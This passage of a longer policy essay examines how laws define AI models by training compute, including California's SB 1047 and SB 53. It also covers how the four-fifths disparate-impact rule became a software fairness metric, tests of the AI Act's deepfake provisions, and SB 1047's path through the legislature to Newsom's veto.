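This is one reading of the text, and a court could have avoided the result in several ways. Another part of the definition covered any copy of a covered model "combined with other software", with no minimum cost. Most models reach users as part of an app, so a $1 million fine-tune could have counted as a derivative under that part. But the limits in (f)(3) would then have had very little effect. California courts can also correct an obvious drafting error. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the state Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in the legal definition of insanity. To correct SB 1047, a court could have relied on the June text as evidence of the original scheme, and on a clause calling for liberal construction.

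The original developer would have kept some duties even on the literal reading. It would have had to describe in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning however much it cost. It would also have had to take reasonable care over the risks of the original model, including the risk that the model would materially enable a disaster.

### Testing the thresholds against 2026

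The main threshold has worked less well than its drafters hoped. SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sets no minimum cost, so its coverage doesn't shrink as prices drop, as it would have under SB 1047. It also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) as well as the original run, which avoids some of SB 1047's problems with staged training. The law still has no performance test.

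Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added that many had used far less and that people tended to overestimate the figures, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted that Anthropic had clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The totals therefore seem to count much the same training as SB 53 does.

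Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not frontier models under California law. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but that duty would not apply to these models. Anthropic may well have published similar information anyway.

Anthropic itself could still be covered by the law. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained at least one frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model is enough for the law to apply to the company. A rival that reached the same abilities without ever crossing the threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer, however dangerous its models were.

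The final version of SB 1047 would not have covered these Claude models either. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations fell below the original threshold, and the $100 million minimum training cost would have prevented the agency from covering it by lowering that threshold. The May 2024 version would have covered them, because a model that advances the frontier in 2026 clearly outperforms what 10²⁶ operations could produce in 2024.

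When the legislature removed the performance test, Mowshowitz was unhappy but hoped it wouldn't matter much. He expected the biggest models to cost far more than $100 million, so that anyone training a cheaper model in 2026 would be following a bigger one that the law already covered. Kaplan's figures contradict the claim about cheaper models, because some models below the threshold were among the leaders.

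Compute thresholds are hard for outsiders to check. A developer can count its own operations, but outside estimates of Anthropic's totals have been wrong. Mowshowitz acknowledged in 2024 that SB 1047 relied entirely on companies to report whether their models were large enough to be covered. An agency that wanted to verify those reports would need access to training records.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations leaves more room for efficient training, but any fixed number will eventually have the same problem. One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set limits based partly on loss and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing,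 and Kaplan wrote that it can help forecast how strong a model will be. But it doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, which includes much of what they can do in science and programming. A legal limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to shift more of their effort to that stage. It would also require a standard test text, since a model's loss depends on the text it is predicting.

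*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regulating the company's computing as a whole. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing between uses such as serving customers and developing more capable AI, and independent auditors would check the figures. Companies would then move computing away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A company couldn't escape such a cap by training several smaller models, but it could try to relabel its research. A project that makes a model better at finding software bugs might count as safety work, capabilities work or both, and the definition would have to settle which.

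### Two texts from AI safety organisations

Larsen had worked on statutory definitions before. He founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that published a model federal bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. The bill would have created a new agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers by how likely they were to pose major security risks. Companies would have needed permits for systems of high concern. Systems trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations would initially have been in the lowest tier, but the agency could revise the tiers as technology changed.

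This approach combines a number that developers can check in advance with a broader description of the danger, so the law wouldn't depend on the number alone. But it relies heavily on the agency. Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read. He objected more to the agency's powers than to the drafting, but the two are hard to separate because an agency can keep a definition up to date only if the legislature gives it the power to extend the law to new companies.

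The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Its main limits are much lower than California's. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also track AI chips to check that nobody was training larger models in secret.

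backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing, because dangerous training might soon fit on hardware that nobody monitors. The objection has most force against proposals that watch only the largest clusters. MIRI's ban starts at a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, which gives it a margin, though not a permanent one. If training became three times as efficient every year, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after about four years what 10²⁶ achieve now.

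MIRI's draft would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training, in an attempt to preserve the margin. Forbidden research is harder to define than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips but would have to judge whether a paper on filtering training data was really about making models more capable. The researchers themselves might not know when they start. Larsen and Dean name Plan S, a short version of the agreement, as one of two longer-lasting regimes that their own proposal could allow time to set up. They endorse the policy, but that doesn't settle whether lawyers could turn its definition of forbidden research into something a court could apply.

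## Turning a legal rule into a technical measure

Researchers also work in the opposite direction, turning an existing law into something a program can compute. The best-known example comes from American employment law. Many software packages that check algorithms for fairness include a test often called "disparate impact". It compares how often two groups get a good outcome and usually flags a problem when the ratio falls to about 0.8. To lawyers, disparate impact is a whole branch of discrimination law, and the 0.8 threshold is a small part of it.

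### The four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer's screening program accepts 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. Four federal agencies published the four-fifths rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under it, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", which here means much the same as disparate impact.

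The word "generally" allows for exceptions, which the same paragraph of the guidelines sets out. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive made the pool of applicants unusual. With 20 men and 20 women, hiring rates of 50% and 35% mean ten hires and seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10,000 of each, rates of 50% and 42% pass the rule with a ratio of 0.84, even though the women get 800 fewer jobs, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. The guidelines apply only to employment decisions and don't cover discrimination by age or disability.

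### How a disparate-impact case proceeds

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally, and Congress wrote this into the statute in 1991. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional order of a case. The worker first shows that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

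Even the statistical step involves legal choices. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn. Someone has to decide whether to compare the women hired with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The choice of test can matter too. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's used a chi-squared test and found one.

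Courts give these significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and 0.3% of white officers had failed a hair drug test. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, far above 0.8. The appeals court still held that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because chance was very unlikely to explain the difference, and it sent the case back for the later steps. A ratio above 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that an employer is within the law, and an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can be within the law if it has a good justification and no better alternative exists.

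### From rule of thumb to fairness metric

Watkins and colleagues traced the fairness metric to a 2015 computer science paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. In that paper, a data set has disparate impact if

Pr(YES | minority) / Pr(YES | majority) ≤ 0.8

where each term is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. Watkins and colleagues put this definition next to the regulation and worked out what someone would have to change to get from one to the other.

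| In the guidelines | In the metric |
|---|---|
| A low ratio is evidence, for certain federal agencies | A low ratio is what disparate impact means |
| Hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | Any yes-or-no decision |
| Each race, sex or ethnic group | Any characteristic, reduced to two values |
| Comparison with the group that has the highest rate | Comparison with the majority group |

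The last two changes can reverse the result. Suppose an employer accepts 40% of white applicants, 25% of Black applicants and 55% of Asian applicants, with white applicants in the majority and equal numbers in the other two groups. A program that combines the two minorities calculates a 40% acceptance rate for them, so the ratio is 1.0 and shows no disparity. The guidelines instead compare each group with the Asian applicants, who have the highest rate. The ratios are then 0.73 for white applicants and 0.45 for Black applicants, both below 0.8.

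The metric also depends on which outcome the programmer counts as favourable. In the Boston case, comparing passes gives 0.99, but comparing failures gives more than 4.

Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing each group's rate by the highest rate, as the guidelines do. For two groups, this means flagging any ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25. (Their printed formula has an upper limit of 5, apparently by mistake, since they use 1.25 when discussing the software.) They don't think a better formula would solve the main problem, because the employer's justification and the search for alternatives would still be missing.

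They call this epistemic trespassing, Ballantyne's term. Computer scientists learn to remove detail so that they can reuse an idea elsewhere, and here the detail they removed was the law. The simplified version then returned to regulated fields such as hiring and lending under its legal name, so a user could easily mistake its output for a legal finding.

Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas, an open-source package, also applied the threshold to other statistics, such as false positive rates. The documentation for Audit-AI, another package, described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission). That is a misreading, because the guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence, not as a violation in itself.

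The paper overstates its case in places. It warns that people had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times, but more than half of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one toolkit that suggested no threshold and didn't call its ratio disparate impact. It also calls the metric "irrelevant" to a legal finding, although its evidence shows only that courts prefer other tests.

The paper warns about automatic fixes. Several toolkits included a "disparate impact remover", based on Feldman's paper, which alters the data until the groups look alike. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests because of race or sex. A developer who used such a tool on test scores to comply with Title VII's rule on disparate impact could therefore violate its ban on adjusting scores.

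### Why EU law resists a fixed test

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European law gives programmers even less guidance. The EU's Court of Justice usually asks whether a rule disadvantages "considerably more" or "far more" people of one group, without naming a figure. It did rely on a figure of 80% in *Moreno*, but this was the share of women among the people affected. A programmer might confuse it with the American four-fifths rule, which compares two groups' success rates. If equal numbers of men and women apply to the employer with rates of 50% and 35%, women make up only 57% of the people rejected. The American rule would flag that result, but 57% is well below the 80% in *Moreno*.

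Tests based on shares also work badly for minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that adopts a policy harming all 10 Black employees. If the test is whether most of the people harmed are Black, the company can pass by also harming 10 white employees, even though the policy then harms every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones. The weakness was harder to see in the early European cases, which concerned sex discrimination, because women and men are about equal in number.

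Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group before a program can count anything. In a case about a lender that asked some customers for extra identification, the Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin. A Swedish court was more flexible, accepting that a job's language requirement could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish without requiring a particular ethnic group to be identified, though it found the language requirement justified.

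Wachter and colleagues think these decisions belong to judges, legislators and regulators, who have the democratic legitimacy to make them. A developer who builds a threshold into software takes the decision away from those institutions. This is a good argument against letting software make the legal judgement, but Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the law's vagueness has also led to contradictory tests and uneven protection across Europe, and that it can favour a discriminator who picks the most flattering metric. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave their value judgements unstated.

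### What a simplified measure is good for

Wachter and colleagues propose that software routinely calculate a statistic called conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups within relevant categories as well as overall. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for one job, and the employer accepts half of each group. For a second job, 20 men and 80 women apply, and the employer accepts a tenth of each group. Overall, 42% of the men and 18% of the women succeed, a ratio of 0.43, yet men and women do equally well within each job. The figures would serve as an "early warning system", but a court would still have to decide their legal meaning, including whether comparing applicants within each job is right, since the employer might have steered women towards the second job.

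The four-fifths rule began as a quick way for agencies with few staff to pick out hiring practices worth investigating. A company can also use the ratio as a reason to call a lawyer. Honest labelling helps, but it has limits. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

Some legal rules translate much better. Cohen and Nissim's mathematical definition of "singling out", the European privacy concept, is a good example. The rule concerns what someone can do with a data set, which is already close to a mathematical question, and it involves no employer's justification for a court to weigh. They proved that differential privacy always meets their definition. (Differential privacy adds random noise so that the results barely depend on any one person.)

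Even so, Feigenbaum and Weitzner describe the proof as covering one aspect of the EU's data protection law. A company could pass the test and still have collected the data illegally. Computer scientists and lawyers at a 2023 workshop similarly noted that formal definitions such as differential privacy don't always cover everything that privacy law protects (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, 2023).

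### Testing the AI Act's deepfake rules on photographs

A technical measure can also expose a problem in a law's wording. In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) compared the AI Act's rules with what cameras and editing software do. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person.

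Some Samsung phones recognise the moon in a photo and add detail that the camera didn't capture. Meding and Sorge think the result usually isn't a deepfake, because the moon does look like that. But when one user photographed a computer screen showing the moon, the phone added detail to that too, and Meding and Sorge consider that image a deepfake. The software did the same thing both times, so no test of the software alone could distinguish the two cases.

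Meding and Sorge's main example is an exception to the duty to mark AI content, for systems that do not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". They made two separate edits to one picture, adding a pistol and slightly changing the brightness around a hand. They then measured each edit's root mean squared difference from the original, which is the square root of the average squared change in pixel values. Both edits scored 1.83. The measure can't distinguish a large change to a few pixels from a slight change to many. For example, changing 1% of the values by 18.3 gives the same score as changing all of them by 1.83.

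Meding and Sorge conclude that the pistol edit might escape the marking duty because it barely alters the data, even though it transforms the meaning. They recommend deleting the words about input data and leaving the "standard editing" exception and the definition of a deepfake to regulators and courts.

The experiment shows convincingly that pixel differences are a poor guide to meaning, but the legal conclusion depends on how one reads "or", which is open to dispute and can't be settled by measuring the pictures. Meding and Sorge read "or" as offering two separate ways to qualify for the exemption. But in ordinary English, someone who doesn't drink tea or coffee drinks neither. Read that way, a system qualifies only if it leaves both the data and the meaning substantially unchanged, so the pistol example isn't exempt. Deleting the words about input data would then widen the exemption rather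 than close a gap. A court would also compare the Act's other language versions, which have equal force.

### US enforcement since 2025

The formula for the four-fifths ratio has not changed since 1978, but its importance to federal agencies has changed quickly. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects alone. According to Knappenberger, the office would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" and presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. On that view, a ratio of 0.7 would prove very little by itself.

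Other agencies have pulled back. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The EEOC also voted on 28 October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, effective immediately.

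Critics of disparate-impact law had long wanted a change like this. Heriot argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. If she is right, the statistical step flags almost every qualification, and the outcome depends mostly on the employer's justification and the alternatives, which the fairness metric does not measure.

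None of these decisions repeals Title VII, and workers can still sue under it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) notes that its disparate-impact provisions cover AI hiring tools. Burrows chaired the EEOC and opposes the administration's policy, but the point follows from the statute. Private lawsuits continue under housing law too. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to an appeals court ruling in a mortgage discrimination case, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). Such a refusal doesn't mean the justices agree with the ruling. They are due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that their decision could affect employment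 law.

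## Taking a bill through the legislature

People outside the legislature prompted many of the changes to SB 1047. A researcher who finds a bad definition in a bill can often get it fixed, but who can fix it depends on the bill's stage. These dates and votes come from LegiPlex, which copies the state's official record.

| Stage | Result | What an outsider could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | September 2023 | The whole approach |
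| Senate policy committees | 9–0 on 2 April, 11–0 on 23 April | Individual clauses |
| Senate Appropriations | 5–0 on 16 May | Provisions that cost the state money |
| Senate floor | 32–1 on 21 May | Mainly votes |
| Assembly policy committees | 8–0 on 18 June, 9–1 on 2 July | Individual clauses |
| Assembly Appropriations | 11–3 on 15 August | Costs and the last big bargains |
| Assembly floor | 48–16 on 28 August | Small fixes until 22 August, then votes |
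| Senate agreement to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 on 29 August | Votes only |
| Governor | Veto on 29 September | One person's decision |

Wiener submitted four of the ten sets of amendments himself, without waiting for a committee vote. Five came through committee votes, and the last came on the Assembly floor. A researcher who convinced Wiener's staff therefore didn't always have to convince a committee too.

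### The author and the sponsors

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author". A "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes the bill or takes charge of promoting it, usually by drafting text, finding witnesses and answering opponents. In Congress and New York, the sponsor is the legislator who introduces the bill.

Wiener first heard about the dangers of AI in conversation. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how its author's former girlfriend explained the subject to Wiener at his office, after preparing in the car on the way. It also cites a New York Times account of Wiener attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. In September 2023 he published an outline, SB 294, as an "intent bill", which describes what a legislator wants to do but contains no binding rules.

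Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who later wrote the overview of the August amendments, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Wiener then looked for organisations to turn the outline into detailed legislation. Three became co-sponsors. Calvin worked for one of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organisation led by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group founded by teenagers. The third was Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that, according to Astral Codex Ten, came up with CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that became part of the bill.

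The sponsors could therefore draw on both technical and legal knowledge from the start. Early versions of the bill still contained the unfortunate phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" and the stray words "in 2024" in the definition of a covered model. Calvin acknowledged in August that critics had spotted real problems and that the bill had improved since Wiener introduced it.

Opponents also scrutinize the interests of a bill's sponsors. Astral Codex Ten reports that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents called the stake a conflict of interest.

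### Letters, hearings and committee staff

An organisation that wants to influence a committee sends it a position letter. The committee's staff quote some of the letters in their analysis of the bill and list the senders under headings such as "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended". At the hearing, each side usually gets two main witnesses, with a few minutes each. Everyone else can give only their name, organisation and position. A point about the wording of a definition is therefore more likely to get attention in a letter or a call to the staff than at the hearing.

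The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several technical organisations among the bill's supporters, including Redwood Research, FAR AI and the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The opponents include the big technology trade associations and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members rent out traffic barriers. The lists don't show whether anyone at these organisations had read the bill.

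In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to the "positive safety determination" clause. By June it was calling the clause's successor, the limited duty exemption, a catch-22, because a developer couldn't test a model before training it. The Chamber overstated its case by adding that this would stop developers from training frontier models at all, since the exemption was optional. But the committee agreed that the clause made little sense.

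The committee responded by abolishing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a safety protocol and assess the risks. The Chamber had won the argument but got a stricter bill, because once critics have shown that a clause doesn't work, legislators decide how to fix it.

The committee's staff also found problems of their own:

- The 5 June text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff looked up the word in a dictionary and worried that it only required developers to try. The new text prohibited the release.
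- An unmodified copy of a model counted as a "derivative", and derivatives were exempt from most duties. A developer could have copied its own model to another machine and claimed the exemption for the copy.
- The bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. The staff pointed out that this might exclude a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have picked up a knife.

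None of these discoveries required knowledge of machine learning. The staff's analysis of fine-tuning was weaker. They took GPT-4's training data to be 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), a figure from a leak posted on Twitter. They compared this with the roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning that, by their reading of OpenAI's guidance, can start to change a model's behaviour. The ratio of 65 million to one led them to doubt whether a developer could be held responsible for a model that others had fine-tuned using nearly a third as much computing as its original training. A researcher could have told them that changing a model's behaviour is much easier than giving it a dangerous new ability, and perhaps supplied better figures.

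The analysis ends with a list of subjects Wiener had agreed to keep working on, including enforcement, whistleblowers, the exclusion for public information and matching the bill's terms to industry usage. This may have been the most useful part of the document for an outsider, because it showed which clauses were still open to change.

### Anthropic's July letter

Appropriations committees consider what a bill will cost the state. They put expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decide on them all at a single hearing, without further testimony, so most of the bargaining happens beforehand. SB 1047 went on the Assembly's suspense file on 7 August and came off, with amendments, on 15 August.

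On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, the committee's chair. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, signed it. Anthropic said it didn't support the bill as written, would support it if the legislature made all the proposed changes, and might support it if the legislature made only some.

The company argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency that prescribed tests could easily choose the wrong ones. It cited its own safety policy as evidence. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch.

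Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but to let them decide what it contained. If weaknesses in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The company compared this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. The laptop's manufacturer can't prevent that, but an AI developer can train its system to refuse to help.

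Gabriel Weil's objection to negligence law applies here too, because Anthropic proposed relying on liability for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

The company had read the enforcement clauses more carefully than Wiener had, and correctly told Wicks that the state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred. It described a covered model as one that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out fine-tuned models. But it can't have overlooked them, since one of its requests was about fine-tuning.

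The table compares some of the company's main requests with the text that the legislature passed.

| Anthropic's request | Final text of SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Let courts consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Yes |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly |
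| Count a fine-tuned model as new if the work costs $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million, on top of the existing computing threshold |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | No |
| Drop the customer checks by operators of computing clusters | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | No |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | No |

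Anthropic would have let the state penalise a developer for publishing no safety plan even if no harm followed, but the final text did not. The company also wanted to narrow the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions, but that power survived. The $10 million figure it asked for seems to have caused the gap for cheaply fine-tuned copies.

Anthropic was not solely responsible for the changes. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that California had a severe budget deficit, which gave Wiener another reason to drop a new state office from the bill while it was in the appropriations committee. The August amendments also addressed the points about fine-tuning and the full shutdown in Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August. The firm still opposed the bill, and there is no evidence that its letter led to either change.

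On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, this time in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company wasn't certain. He was still worried about injunctions and about how the new audits would work, and he listed the requests that the legislature had refused. The letter never asked Newsom to sign the bill, so Astral Codex Ten overstated its position when it later wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support". Amodei also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he thought had given too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

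Anthropic wrote to the right committee before the committee decided, named sections of the bill and offered replacements for them. The company also had influence that a university researcher doesn't have, because it was one of the few companies the bill was likely to cover. Its support would have made it harder for opponents to argue that no developer could comply.

### Objections that no amendment could meet

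OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), the letter called for federal AI policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws". That is a reasonable position, but Wiener could have satisfied it only by withdrawing SB 1047. He replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but that Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

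Some members of Congress took a similar line. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter of 19 August to the Speaker of the Assembly. Its signatories acknowledged that the latest amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but said its "underlying construct" still had substantial problems. Only one more set of amendments followed, three days later. In an earlier letter to Wiener, also on the committee Democrats' website, the writer was more open to compromise and supported some of the bill's provisions.

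Other objections were philosophical. Calvin named Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI, as a critic he respected. As Calvin understood him, Howard thought that publishing a model's weights is publishing a long list of numbers, which the government should never be able to stop. Calvin disagreed, but he didn't accuse Howard of misreading the bill. He was less fair to Fei-Fei Li. On 19 August he called her claim that the shutdown duty applied to open models "just false", although the bill's wording on this had become clear only after she published her article.

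Late objections can help people who want to defeat a bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, cited Li's article when she came out against SB 1047 in August. Her statement came too late to change the text much, but Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign the bill.

### The votes and the veto

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records a vote of 48–16 on 28 August and names the members on each side. Two Republicans voted for the bill and seven Democrats voted against it. Astral Codex Ten instead gives 49–15, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gives 41–7. Assembly members can add or change their votes later the same day, so the 41–7 figure may be an early count. Astral Codex Ten and Bloomberg Law both report the Senate's final vote as 29–9, while the official history and the European Audiovisual Observatory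 report 30–9.

Opposition to the bill grew despite the amendments. Only one senator voted against it in May, but nine did in August, when it was milder and clearer. Calvin had noticed the same pattern outside the legislature, where critics grew louder as the amendments addressed more of their objections. He thought many of them were less concerned about this bill than about what other states might do next.

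The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on the 29th. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate had passed the bill by a large enough majority, but the Assembly's vote was six short of the 54 required. California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor since around 1980, so the veto was effectively final.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even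 the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any new law had to rest on evidence about how AI was developing.

Supporters found Newsom's reason for rejecting the bill incoherent. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that supporters had exempted small models because opponents demanded protection for them, and that Newsom then rejected the bill for leaving small models out, without proposing a stricter one.

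The message makes more sense as an argument for regulating uses instead of models. On that view, a company that adapts a model for legal or medical work should have most of the responsibility for making it safe. Astral Codex Ten raised a strong objection to this reading, which is that it doesn't help with the dangers SB 1047 was about. If terrorists adapt a model to make a weapon, California can't expect them to follow its rules on high-risk uses, so the law can reach only the developer. Newsom also exaggerated his point about basic functions, because the bill's central test was whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model that could do little more than draft emails would have passed easily, though its developer would still have had to pay for an audit.

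Newsom's objection about size was stronger. Calvin had conceded in August that some dangerous models would "definitely" fall outside the bill. He defended the $100 million threshold by arguing that no state law could stop a dangerous model from spreading if it was cheap enough to train. Anthropic later disclosed how little computing some leading models needed, which makes Newsom's objection look stronger still, although those models were neither small nor specialised. The objection was a reason to improve the definition, for instance by restoring the performance test, but it doesn't explain why having no law was better.

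### The political explanation

Astral Codex Ten argues that Newsom's stated reasons had little to do with his decision. Its account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, who blamed a few wealthy opponents with influence over Newsom. The most important was Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and had organised support for him among technology companies. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan also opposed the bill.

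These explanations come from the losing side, and none of them proves why Newsom vetoed the bill. He may have been reluctant to regulate an industry that he described in the veto message as a source of pride for the state. Still, the political explanation fits the facts better than bad drafting does. Newsom didn't mention perjury, the shutdown duty or the Frontier Model Division, and the legislature had already dealt with most of the complaints about them. Public opinion doesn't seem to have been decisive either. In a poll worded jointly by supporters and opponents, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

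Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, give drafting more weight. They argue that the bill drew so much criticism partly because the first version included unfamiliar legal language and perjury penalties that it arguably didn't need. The two explanations are compatible. People who oppose a bill in the spring because of a frightening clause may keep opposing it after the legislature removes the clause, and by August those opponents included people a governor listens to. Even a perfect first draft would have faced the same investors and the same demand to leave AI to Congress.

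### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help develop a new approach. As Fortune (2024) reported, he gave a leading role to Li, who had publicly opposed the bill and had raised $230 million for an AI start-up. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the start-up's investors. Li had misread SB 1047 in print less than two months earlier.

The other two leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a mathematician and computer scientist who ran Berkeley's college of computing, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Cuéllar was also president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published Kohler and Klaus's article. Kohler and Klaus had recommended keeping what they called SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, and the working group later endorsed an approach of the same name.

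The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check them, and that the law protect whistleblowers and set up a system for reporting incidents. It also advised against relying on computing thresholds alone. The report didn't take a position on any particular bill.

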